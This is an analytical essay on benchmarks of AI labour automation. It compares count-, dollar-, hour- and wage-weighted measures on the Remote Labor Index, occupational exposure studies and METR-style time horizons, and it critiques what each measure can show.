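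Projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The median price was $200, and the highest was $22,500. The professionals reported these figures themselves. The price is what they earned or, in some cases, what they considered fair for redoing the work from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so a five-year-old project probably has too little weight compared with a recent one.

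Prices are available for only 95% of the 240 projects. The published average price of $632.60 leaves out the projects without a price, so it is higher than the roughly $600 obtained by dividing the $143,991 total by 240. Completing an unpriced project raises an AI system's completion count but adds nothing to its dollar total.

The 240 projects aren't a random sample of remote work. The team excluded work that requires talking to clients or collaborating with others. They also left out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. A success rate on the index therefore probably understates the share of all freelance projects that AI can complete. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are too self-contained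 for a high score to mean AI could take over a whole profession.

### How evaluators judge the projects

Three human evaluators independently judge every AI deliverable, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's deliverable and assesses whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. A judgment took only 11.4 minutes on average, partly because many AI deliverables had obvious faults, such as an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes.

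Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.9% of deliverables at random would agree just as often.

The team's own checks are more informative. The team audited every success, which should have removed most false ones. Two members also rejudged AI deliverables for 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. This result gives 95% confidence only that evaluators wrongly reject at most 5.8% of deliverables. The best AI system's success rate was 2.5%, so correcting errors at that rate could more than triple it.

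### Completed projects and dollars earned

The main measure is the automation rate, a count-weighted score. Dollars earned is the total price of the projects that an AI system completed, and dividing it by the total price of all the projects gives a price-weighted score. With sᵢ for a project's result and pᵢ for its price, as before, the two measures are

automation rate = Σsᵢ / 240

share of dollars = Σpᵢsᵢ / $143,991

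Mazeika and colleagues tested six AI agents, which are systems that can use software to carry out multi-step jobs. An October 2025 version of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives the automation rates to two decimal places, and these match whole numbers of projects out of 240. The project counts and the last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of dollars | Dollars per completed project |
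|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Grok 4 ties for second by projects completed but ranks fourth by dollars earned. GPT-5 completed one fewer project than Grok 4 but earned more. The table gives GPT-5's results with text commands, which was its better setup. When it operated a computer through the screen instead, it completed two projects and earned $858, the same amount Grok 4 earned with five.

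Every agent's share of the dollars is less than half its automation rate. This gap could arise even if price had nothing to do with success, so it doesn't show that AI can do only the cheap projects, though the successes do include some small jobs, such as two Halloween-themed advertisements for Facebook. A few expensive projects pull the average price far above the median, so a small group chosen without regard to price will usually average less than $600. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). On that assumption, six projects drawn at random would average $287 or less about 30% of the time.

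All six agents average less than $300 per completed project, but they may have completed many of the same projects, so their averages may not be independent evidence. The 2025 results are compatible with AI doing worse on expensive projects, but they don't establish that it does.

### How far one project could move the result

One more completed project would raise any agent's automation rate by 0.4 points, but its effect on the dollar result depends on the project's price. One more project at the median price would have raised Manus's share of the dollars from 1.2% to 1.3%, while the most expensive project would have raised it to 16.8%. One more project at the average price would have moved Grok 4 from fourth place to second.

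The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index accounts for 15.6% of the dollars, which limits the effective number of tasks to about 36 under dollar weights. A single success or failure can therefore affect the dollar-weighted result more than all the other differences between the agents.

The automation rates are also uncertain. Six successes in 240 projects give a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 5.4%, and two successes give one of about 0.1% to 3.0%. Scale AI's page lists "±0.00" next to each rate, with a note that the automation rate has no confidence interval. Leaving out the interval is reasonable if the rate only describes these 240 projects, but a forecast about other freelance work needs one.

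### Autoflation

The third measure, autoflation, is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects would fall if a client used the cheapest successful method for each. For each project, cᵢ is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it, or infinity if none did. The formula is

autoflation = 1 − Σmin(pᵢ, cᵢ) / Σpᵢ

Autoflation uses the professional's price for any project that AI fails to complete or completes at a higher cost. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $100 and $900. An agent completes the first for $10, and no agent can complete the second. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, even though AI completed half the projects.

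Autoflation is closely related to a price-weighted score, but it subtracts the cost of running the AI and combines the successes of all the agents. A new agent that earns a lot by completing the same projects as earlier ones, at the same cost, adds nothing to autoflation.

Mazeika and colleagues show autoflation only in a chart, but their other numbers set limits on it. Manus earned $1,720 on six projects, and no run cost more than $30, so using Manus for those six would save at least $1,540, or 1.1% of the total price. The six agents and GPT-5's second setup together earned $6,626, so autoflation across all seven can't exceed 4.6%. It would reach 4.6% only if the runs were free and no two of the seven completed the same project.

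The leaderboard describes a similar measure, "cost savings", as the average percentage that one agent saves per project. This average gives every project equal weight. In the two-project example, the agent saves 90% on one project and nothing on the other, so its cost savings are 45%, while autoflation is 9%. A quoted percentage saved is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the name of the measure.

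Both measures leave out the cost of generating the deliverables and checking which ones succeed. Generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, so trying an agent on all 240 projects would cost about $560. Judging each result once would take about 46 hours. At $22 an hour, the average project price divided by the average completion time, that adds about $1,000. Together these costs would equal about nine tenths of the $1,720 that Manus earned. The evaluators could also compare each result with a professional's deliverable, which a client wouldn't have. A client could save money by trying the agent only on projects where it seems likely to succeed.

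### Missing dollar results for 2026

Newer agents complete many more of the projects. By July 2026, the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays a figure of 41.3% that Anthropic published for Fable 5.2 in November. The public results don't show whether dollars earned rose to match. Scale Labs' July leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines dollars earned but lists only automation rates. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the results for Fable 5 and two other new models, gives no dollar amounts either. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, which takes its results from both organisations' leaderboards, also uses the automation rate as its headline measure.

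The automation rate can't substitute for the missing figure. Fable 5's 15.8% corresponds to about 38 projects. If all of them came from the cheaper half of the set, they would be worth at most $7,600, or 5.3% of the set's total dollar value. If they included the most expensive project, they would be worth at least 15.6%. Publishing the total price of the completed projects would supply the missing figure without revealing anything about the private projects.

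Calculating autoflation for the new models would also require their running costs, which have gone up. In 2025 no run cost more than $30. The Center for AI Safety now allows $50 per project by default and $150 for Fable 5. A run that uses the full $150 saves $50 on a project at the median price of $200. On a project priced below $150 it saves nothing, although a success still raises both the automation rate and the dollars earned.

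## Occupations with very different hourly rates

A benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. To estimate how much of a workforce's work AI could do, researchers also need to know how much time workers spend on each kind of task and how much weight to give each occupation. They choose between weighting by hours and weighting by dollars only when they combine occupations, because official statistics report wages by occupation, not by task.

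### From tasks to a workforce

Start with a single occupation. Suppose its members spend a share uₖ of their working time on task k, and AI can do a share sₖ of that task. The share of the occupation's hours that AI can do is

Aₒ = Σuₖsₖ

A task's share of working time depends on both how long it takes and how often people do it. Someone who writes a two-hour report once a month spends 24 hours a year on it, while ten five-minute emails each workday take the same person about 200 hours.

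To combine occupations, let Hₒ be the total hours that everyone in an occupation works in a year and rₒ their average hourly wage. The occupation's wage bill is then Hₒrₒ, and there are two ways to calculate the total:

share of hours = ΣHₒAₒ / ΣHₒ

share of wages = ΣHₒrₒAₒ / ΣHₒrₒ

These are the time-weighted and wage-weighted scores again, with occupations in place of tasks, so the covariance formula also gives the gap between them.

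In an invented example, one million clerks earn $20 an hour and 250,000 consultants earn $80. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, each group earns $40 billion in total, but the clerks work 80% of the hours.

| AI can do | Share of all hours | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the clerks' hours and 10% of the consultants' | 42% | 30% |
| 10% of the clerks' hours and 50% of the consultants' | 18% | 30% |

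The share of wages is the same in both cases because the two groups have equal wage bills, but the share of hours falls by more than half from the first case to the second. With these two groups, a wage share of 30% can go with any hour share from 12% to 48%.

Publishing both the wage and hour totals would remove most of this ambiguity. In both cases AI can do work that costs $24 billion in wages, but that work takes 1.05 billion hours when AI is better at the clerks' work and 0.45 billion when it is better at the consultants'. Dividing wages by hours gives average pay of about $23 an hour in the first case and $53 in the second.

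### Pay gaps in official statistics

Real pay gaps can be smaller than the fourfold gap in the example. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, value GDPval tasks as the benchmark's creators do, using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' median wages for May 2024. For any category with only one occupation, dividing their dollar value by the hours gives the wage. They also list how many people work in each category. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming everyone works the same hours.

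| Occupation | Median hourly wage | Workers | Share of the four occupations' hours | Share of their pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | $72 | 0.75 million | 22% | 28% |
| Software developers | $64 | 1.65 million | 48% | 55% |
| Production supervisors | $34 | 0.69 million | 20% | 12% |
| Child, family and school social workers | $28 | 0.38 million | 11% | 5% |

If AI could do half of the lawyers' work and nothing else, it would cover 11% of the hours and 14% of the pay. Half of the social workers' work would be 5.5% of the hours and 2.7% of the pay. Lawyers earn about 2.6 times as much an hour as social workers. That difference can halve or double an occupation's influence relative to another, but it is too small to produce the 24-point swing in the invented example.

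The pay shares are approximate because calculating a wage bill requires mean wages, which are usually higher than medians. When Zeinali and colleagues switched from medians to means, the average value of the work their best model completed rose by 15%, from $74.19 to $85.57 per task, while the hours saved didn't change.

Broad occupational groups average out much of the variation in pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), production workers had 5.7% of US jobs in May 2024 and earned an average of $50,090 a year, compared with $67,920 for all workers, so they received about 4.2% of all wages, assuming equal hours. In the 2026 edition, which covers May 2025, construction and extraction workers had 4.1% of jobs and earned an average of $65,360, compared with $69,770 for all workers, which gives them about 3.8% of all wages on the same assumption.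 A forecast that uses groups this broad will show a smaller difference between time-weighted and wage-weighted results than one that uses individual occupations.

### How much time workers spend on each task

Weighting occupations can't correct errors in the share of time assigned to each task within an occupation. Most studies of AI and jobs start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. O\*NET reports how often people do each task and how important they consider it, but not how long it takes, so researchers have used substitutes for time data. For example, a widely cited method by Eloundou and colleagues gives an occupation's core tasks a weight of 1 and its supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5.

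Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated the missing time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. They multiplied how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers choose from categories ranging from "hourly or more" to less than once a year. "Hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, and "several times daily" as twice.

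The team first asked a language model for the task durations directly, but combining its answers with the frequencies gave more hours than people work. They then had GPT-5.2 compare an occupation's tasks in pairs and choose the longer one, discarded the answers it was unsure about, and used the rest to rank the tasks by duration. They converted the ranking into hours with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The durations had to follow the ranking, with a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks, and all the tasks together had to fill a seven-hour day. If several solutions were possible, the program selected the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks.

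A ranking alone gives little information about how working hours are divided among tasks. Suppose an occupation has only a short task that people do twice a day and a longer one that they do every other day. The longer task could take up between 20% and 100% of working time without violating the ranking or the seven-hour limit. Real occupations have about 20 tasks each, which narrows the range, and the minimum gaps narrow it further. But those gaps are an assumption, and for 64% of occupations they made the problem impossible to solve until the team dropped part of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks.

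Even then, some uncertainty remained. For each occupation, the team compared the published solution with the most different one it found. The two were on average 1.5 hours apart, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Moving slightly more than an hour a day from one task to another would produce a difference of that size. If one of those tasks is exposed to AI and the other isn't, the occupation's exposed time changes by about 15 percentage points.

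To validate the ranking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 14 to 23 workers from each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, and had them rank their occupation's tasks by duration. The team kept the 10 or 11 workers in each occupation who passed its comprehension and quality checks. The correlation between the workers' combined ranking and the estimated one (Kendall's τ) was between 0.50 and 0.66. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put 75% to 83% of task pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant in four of the five occupations, and individual workers agreed with the combined ranking of the others in their occupation about as closely as the estimated ranking did. This is decent evidence for the order of the durations, but it doesn't test the time shares, because the workers never reported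 how many hours they spend on each task.

The estimates also have a rank correlation of 0.55 with an earlier set, which Anthropic researchers produced by asking a language model directly for the time shares. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their cutoff for unsure answers partly to maximise the correlation.

### What changes with time shares

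The new weights make a large difference for some occupations. Here, a task counts as exposed if a language model could roughly halve the time it takes. The task shares give core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
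| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI can help massage therapists write treatment plans, keep records and refer clients to other therapists, but they spend most of the day giving massages. Actuaries have many tasks that AI can't help with much, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but these take little time compared with analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

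Exposed time also differs from the time AI could take over, so using exposure as Aₒ in the formulas above would overstate how much of the work AI can do. If AI only halved the time for each exposed task, actuaries would save about 44% of their hours, not the 89% that are exposed.

Time weights lower exposure in most occupations but raise it in the most exposed ones. They also change 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements include actuaries, economists and statisticians. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that quick transactions, such as updating a record or answering an inquiry, take up less of clerical workers' time than the number of such tasks suggests.

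Four of the 11 occupations that dropped out of the top 25, including bookkeeping clerks, have a higher exposure by time than by tasks. They dropped out because other occupations rose further, which raised the score needed for 25th place from 73% to 87%. Their absence from the list therefore does not show that clerical work is safe. It is also uncertain exactly which occupations belong on the list, since the last 12 places are only four points apart.

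The frequency categories may also contribute to the result. A customer service representative who answers 60 calls a day gets the same frequency category for that task as one who answers seven. Quick tasks that people repeat all day could therefore be assigned too little time, and clerical jobs have many of them. Still, the old weights were probably worse, because whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in the estimated time shares.

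### Staff and salaries in the UK Civil Service

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* by Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) allows staff time and pay to be compared directly across a whole workforce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts. It and seven other language models then estimated how much of each task current AI systems could do. The team reweighted the results to match the actual workforce of the departments covered, equivalent to 491,710 full-time staff.

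The average exposure is 36.3% when each full-time post counts equally. Multiplying each post's exposure by its salary gives £7.54 billion out of a total of £21.08 billion, or 35.8%. The choice of unit therefore changes the average by only half a percentage point.

The gap is small because pay and exposure are only weakly related. Average exposure varies from 30% to 37% between Civil Service grades, so weighting the grades by pay couldn't move the average outside that range. The most exposed quarter of staff have an average exposure of 48% and earn about £37,200 a year on average, based on published salary totals divided by staff numbers. Everyone else has an average exposure of 33% and earns about £44,700. These differences in pay and exposure are enough to explain the half-point gap.

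Other choices in the study matter far more. When Ledingham and colleagues rescored a sample of the tasks with older versions of two of the models, average scores fell by about 10 percentage points. Fifteen human experts who scored 71 of the tasks rated them about 4 points higher than the eight models did.

The time shares are cruder than in the Stanford study. Ledingham and colleagues assume that adverts list the most time-consuming duties first, and they give each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it. In an advert with eight tasks, the first would take up 28% of the job and the last 4%. They chose this rate after talking to hiring managers and didn't formally test it, although other rates gave similar overall results. Adverts may also leave out routine administration, which AI can often do.

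The study's simulation of smaller teams shows more clearly that staff numbers and pay can change by different amounts. A language model reorganised 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. Total posts fell by 6.4%, but junior posts fell by 13.6% while senior posts rose by 1.5%. Pay would therefore fall by a smaller percentage than headcount. No department has carried out the model's proposals, but they show how two employers could save the same amount of money while cutting very different numbers of jobs.

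### Dollars and hours per unit of energy

Zeinali and colleagues also report results in both units, but for AI models rather than a workforce. They ran five models on GDPval's 220 public tasks and measured the energy each used. A language model judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's. If so, the AI got credit for the expert's hours times the median wage, minus its running cost. The time saved was the expert's time minus the AI's. They then divided both results by the energy used, in megajoules (MJ). One megajoule would run a high-end AI chip for about 24 minutes.

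The five models rank in the same order in dollars and in hours. Gemma 4 31B leads with $417.50 and 10.9 hours per megajoule, and Qwen3.6-27B is last with $123.40 and 2.4 hours. The dollar and hour rankings also match before dividing by energy, but GLM 5.2 is then first, at about $72 and 1.6 hours per task. The two units would rank the models differently only if some models were relatively better at highly paid work, and these five apparently don't differ enough in this way.

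The ranking of the 13 occupational categories depends on the unit. The table gives GLM 5.2's results for four of them, with each wage calculated from the published values and hours.

| Category | Value of an expert's hour | Net dollars per MJ | Hours saved per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | $64 | $524 (1st) | 7.3 (2nd) |
| Architecture and engineering | $49 | $414 (2nd) | 7.9 (1st) |
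| Legal | $72 | $150 (7th) | 1.5 (13th) |
| Personal care and service | $17 | $134 (9th) | 7.2 (3rd) |

With the same energy, GLM 5.2 saves almost five times as many hours on personal care work, such as planning a hotel guest's itinerary, as on legal work, but the hours saved on legal work are worth slightly more in wages. The other categories move less between the time-weighted and wage-weighted rankings, which have a rank correlation of about 0.74.

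Wages explain only part of the difference. The legal tasks the AI succeeded at took experts only 1.3 hours on average, so subtracting the AI's 23 minutes removes a large part of the time saved. Without that subtraction, legal work would rank 11th by hours instead of 13th.

The legal result also depends on only five tasks, all from lawyers. Its 95% interval runs from $22 to $370 per megajoule, so the dollar ranking of legal and personal care work could easily be reversed. The difference in hours is better supported, since the intervals don't overlap (0.1 to 4.3 hours for legal work and 4.5 to 14.1 for personal care). But these intervals don't account for errors by the AI judge, and human experts agreed with it on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

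Zeinali and colleagues don't use wage-bill weights to combine occupations, because their results are already in dollars and such weights would count wages twice. If AI can do half of the clerks' work and a tenth of the consultants', it does $10 worth of work per clerk hour and $8 per consultant hour. Weighting by hours gives an average of $9.60, which is 30% of the average wage of $32. Swapping the two shares leaves this average unchanged, whereas weighting by wage bill would give $9 before the swap and $21 after it. Wage-bill weights are correct when each occupation's result is a percentage of its hours rather than an amount in dollars.

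An alternative weighting gives each sector of the economy its share of GDP and divides that share among the sector's GDPval occupations by employment. This doesn't treat hours equally either. Social workers get 3.8% of the total weight and lawyers 1.5%, although there are twice as many lawyers, so each social worker counts about five times as much as each lawyer. One reason is that a sector's whole weight goes to the few occupations that GDPval covers. The averages are useful for comparing AI models on the same tasks, but they don't show what share of US working hours or wages AI could replace.

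### What a wage measures

The usual economic case for wage weights is that an employer keeps adding hours of labour as long as another hour brings in more than it costs. In a competitive market, the wage should therefore be close to the market value of what the last hour hired produces. If so, an hour of the consultants' work produces about four times as much value as an hour of the clerks', and an estimate of economic output should count it four times as much.

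However, the last hour may be worth much less than the others. A hospital might be willing to pay $200 an hour for its first hours of nursing each day but only $40 an hour for the last. If nurses are plentiful enough that all of them earn $40 an hour, their wage bill greatly understates what the hospital would lose without them. Scarcity can also raise a wage when the work stays the same. If half the consultants retired, the rest could charge more, and a wage-weighted measure would give each hour of their work more weight.

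AI could have the opposite effect. Suppose AI can do half of the consultants' hours and a tenth of the clerks', and competition from AI halves the consultants' pay to $40. The share of wages that AI can do then falls from 30% to 23%, even though AI can do the same work as before. Using wages from a base year avoids this problem, but the weights no longer reflect current wages.

Pay also depends on factors that have little to do with what the work produces. A licensing rule that keeps newcomers out of an occupation can raise its members' wages. People in expensive cities often earn more than people who do the same job elsewhere. A strong union can raise pay, while an employer with few local competitors can keep it below the value of the work. Wages can therefore overstate or understate the value of output, by amounts that may differ between occupations.

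Defenders of wage weights can reply that employers have to pay these premiums, whatever their cause. A firm that no longer needs an hour of licensed work in an expensive city saves the full wage. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses wages in this way. It estimates how much time people in 263 occupations spend on tasks that computer vision could help with, then scales up by wages and employment. Automation would be worth the cost to individual firms for about 11% of the pay for those tasks. The equivalent share of hours is probably lower, because expensive labour is easier to replace at a profit.

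This reply works for labour costs but doesn't show that wages measure the value of output. The Civil Service shows the difference because it sells few of its services and sets pay largely by grade. The £7.54 billion is what the government pays for work that AI could technically do, not what the public would pay for it. Ledingham and colleagues stress that it isn't a forecast of savings either. Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their dollar values and suggest checking them against independent expert valuations.

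Distorted wages change the wage-weighted share only if the distortion is correlated with what AI can do. If licensing raised pay by 20% in some occupations, but AI was equally good at licensed and unlicensed work, the share would stay the same. The licensing premium might be correlated with what AI can do, however, because a rule that only a licensed person may do certain work can also keep AI from doing it.

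### The case for counting every hour equally

Someone concerned about workers has a reason to weight tasks by hours even if wages measure output perfectly. If a consultant earns four times as much as a clerk, wage weights count the work of 100,000 clerks the same as the work of 25,000 consultants, even though AI that could do all the clerks' work would affect four times as many people.

Equal weights for hours also follow from a common assumption about money. Suppose an extra dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income, in exact proportion, so that it means four times as much to a clerk as to a consultant. If everyone works the same number of hours, income is proportional to the wage, and each dollar of lost pay should get a weight of 1/rₒ. The wage then cancels out:

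Σ(Hₒrₒ × Aₒ) × (1/rₒ) = ΣHₒAₒ

On this assumption, adding up the hours is the same as adding up the lost pay, weighted by how much it matters to each worker. The assumption works best for small losses. Someone who loses a whole job also loses security and perhaps a career, which neither hours nor wages measure.

The main reply is that hours of work aren't interchangeable. A lawyer's hour depends on years of training, which the wage at least partly pays for but a count of working hours leaves out. Replacing a thousand hours of specialist work can also change a company's output far more than replacing a thousand hours of filing, but a total in hours counts the two equally.

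Weighting by hours also introduces a distortion, because a slow or badly organised workplace needs more hours for the same result and so its work gets more weight. The gap between METR's contractors and the repository's own maintainers shows how large such differences can be. Higher wages for faster workers could offset some of this, but only if the data recorded each worker's pay and speed, and most studies have just one average wage per occupation.

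## Whether task length or task price predicts AI success

A task's weight determines how much it counts in a score, but not whether AI will be able to do it next year. Suppose two AI systems can each do 40% of a company's working hours. One does every task of up to three hours and none of the longer ones. The other does some short tasks and some long ones, with no visible pattern. Their time-weighted scores are equal, but only the first system's results help with forecasting, because AI will probably be able to do the tasks just over three hours next. Forecasters therefore need a measure that ranks tasks by how hard they are for AI and that is known before any AI has tried them. The two obvious candidates are length and price.

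### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues start with a human completion time for each task and about eight attempts at it by each model. They count each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, they set the success threshold at human performance. For the eight-hour research tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

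They then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results. The curve is a straight line when success is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the task's human completion time, and h and b are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b is β from the earlier horizon formula, converted to give the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles.

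*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a typical slope of about 0.6 for METR's software tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon and this slope would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

Exam designers often use a similar curve, but they estimate each question's difficulty from the answers people give. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. This lets them predict AI success on a task that no AI has attempted, but the prediction's accuracy depends on how closely task length tracks difficulty.

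### The same fit with dollars

A dollar horizon replaces t with the task's price and h with the price at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If every task has the same hourly rate, this changes only the unit, not the slope or the quality of the fit. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for their cost comparison, the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, becomes $263. A dollar horizon adds information only if tasks of the same length have different prices.

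Fitting AI success against task price would require a price for every task, in one year's money, that doesn't depend on whether AI can already do the work. The prices would also need to range widely, from tasks the model nearly always completes to tasks it nearly always fails. METR's tasks take from one second to 30 hours, or cost from 4 cents to about $4,300 at the engineer's rate. Engineering work isn't sold in 4-cent amounts, so market prices can't cover the bottom of that range. Success would also have to fall as price rises.

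### Where longer tasks are harder

The best evidence that task length predicts AI success comes from software tasks. Across 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models. That figure is high partly because the tasks vary so widely in length. Sixty-six of them take people 30 seconds or less, and success drops abruptly between these and the longer ones. Length is probably less useful for predicting whether AI will do better on a two-hour task than on a four-hour one.

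Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty rises with length overall but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

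They also found that repeated attempts by one model at one task have the same outcome more often than they would if task length alone determined the model's chance of success. In that case, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some tasks are evidently much easier for models than others of the same length.

People and models also score lower on OfficeVal's longer office tasks. Zhou and colleagues say the decline is particularly pronounced for models, but their totals only partly support this. Weighting tasks by hours instead of counting them equally lowers the scores of Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3 by a smaller percentage than it lowers the human score.

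OfficeVal's totals suggest that task length predicts AI success better than price does, but the evidence is weak. Weighting by price lowers every model's score, as weighting by hours does, so models tend to do worse on expensive tasks too. The average drop for the five models is almost the same, 2.9 points with hours and 3.0 with prices. But prices vary more than hours, so a weaker correlation with score is enough to produce the same drop. If both follow a log-normal distribution, their means and medians imply coefficients of variation of 0.56 for hours and 0.90 for prices, and the correlation between price and score is only about 0.6 times as strong as the one between length and score. This calculation uses summary figures for 100 tasks, and most of the prices are estimates.

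*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop computer tasks for AI agents, groups its tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Longer tasks are more often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take over two hours, 76% are hard, compared with 57% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours. But 44% of the tasks under 30 minutes are also hard, largely because they involve reading and interacting with the screen.

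Long tasks may be harder because they have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a fatal mistake. The long tasks in a sample may also be of a harder kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve fitted across tasks can't separate these two explanations. The relationship between length and success should carry over to new work if mistakes accumulate with length, but if it comes from the choice of tasks, another sample could show a different slope or none at all.

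### Where length predicts little

The Remote Labor Index, the set of 240 freelance projects, shows no such decline. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professionals had needed and compared the success rates of the newest models it had tested across the groups. Success was flat or rose slightly with length, so the center decided not to report time horizons. A skilled person can transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but AI still can't do either. Current models also finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

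The models completed few projects, but there seem to be enough to detect a decline as steep as the one found on METR's tasks, where the slope was 0.6. Claude Fable 5, the most successful model, completed about 38. If the project lengths are log-normal, their published mean and median imply a standard deviation of about two doublings, which gives Fable 5's slope a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.18. A flat result with that margin rules out a slope of 0.6. This check is rough because the center shows its result only in a chart.

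Mixing different kinds of projects could still hide an effect of length. Suppose AI fails at three-hour music transcriptions and succeeds at many 30-hour coding projects. The overall trend line could then be flat even if longer projects were harder within each category. Errors in the professionals' self-reported times would also flatten it. But a forecaster who knew only the length of a remote project would have little idea whether AI could do it.

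A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), also found a weak relationship between task length and success. It used 12,078 examples of 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work rated the answers of 41 language models and estimated how long each task takes. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers did. From that average, the predicted success rate for a task ten times as long is only 6.6 percentage points lower.

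The table compares slopes per doubling of task length, converted from the published figures where necessary. It includes METR's minimum slope of 0.25. If more than half of the models tested on a benchmark have a slope below this, METR considers the link between task length and success too weak for a meaningful horizon.

| Tasks | Slope per doubling | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
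|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, typical model | 0.60 | 12% | 5 |
| METR's software tasks, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 25% | 19 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 30% | 47 |
| O\*NET text tasks, steepest job family | 0.12 | 40% | 3,600 |
| O\*NET text tasks, all | 0.08 | 43% | 136,000 |

When the slope is shallow, a horizon no longer helps anyone decide which tasks to give to AI, as the last column shows. On the O\*NET tasks, the length at which models succeed half the time is about 136,000 times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. A 50% horizon of 100 hours would then correspond to an 80% horizon of under three seconds.

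Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between their slope and METR's. When they refit METR's data without its shortest tasks, the slope hardly changed. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the gap only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. Subject matter doesn't explain the gap either, because their computer and mathematical tasks have a slope of only 0.09.

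The format of the tasks could matter more. Every prompt had to contain all the information the model needed, and answers could be no longer than 700 words. A worker who says a report takes two days may be including time spent finding data that the model was given in the prompt. So the model's part of a long job may have been only slightly longer than its part of a short one. METR's agents, by contrast, had to carry out the whole task, and a program checked the result.

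Even where length predicts success, tasks of the same length can be harder for AI in one field than in another. METR's July 2025 study of several domains covered nine benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, far longer than those for visual computer use. For OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed the slope of 0.6 from its software tasks. The short horizon on OSWorld therefore indicates that agents were bad at such work, but does not show that longer tasks were harder. OSWorld's designers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can make a task of any length fail.

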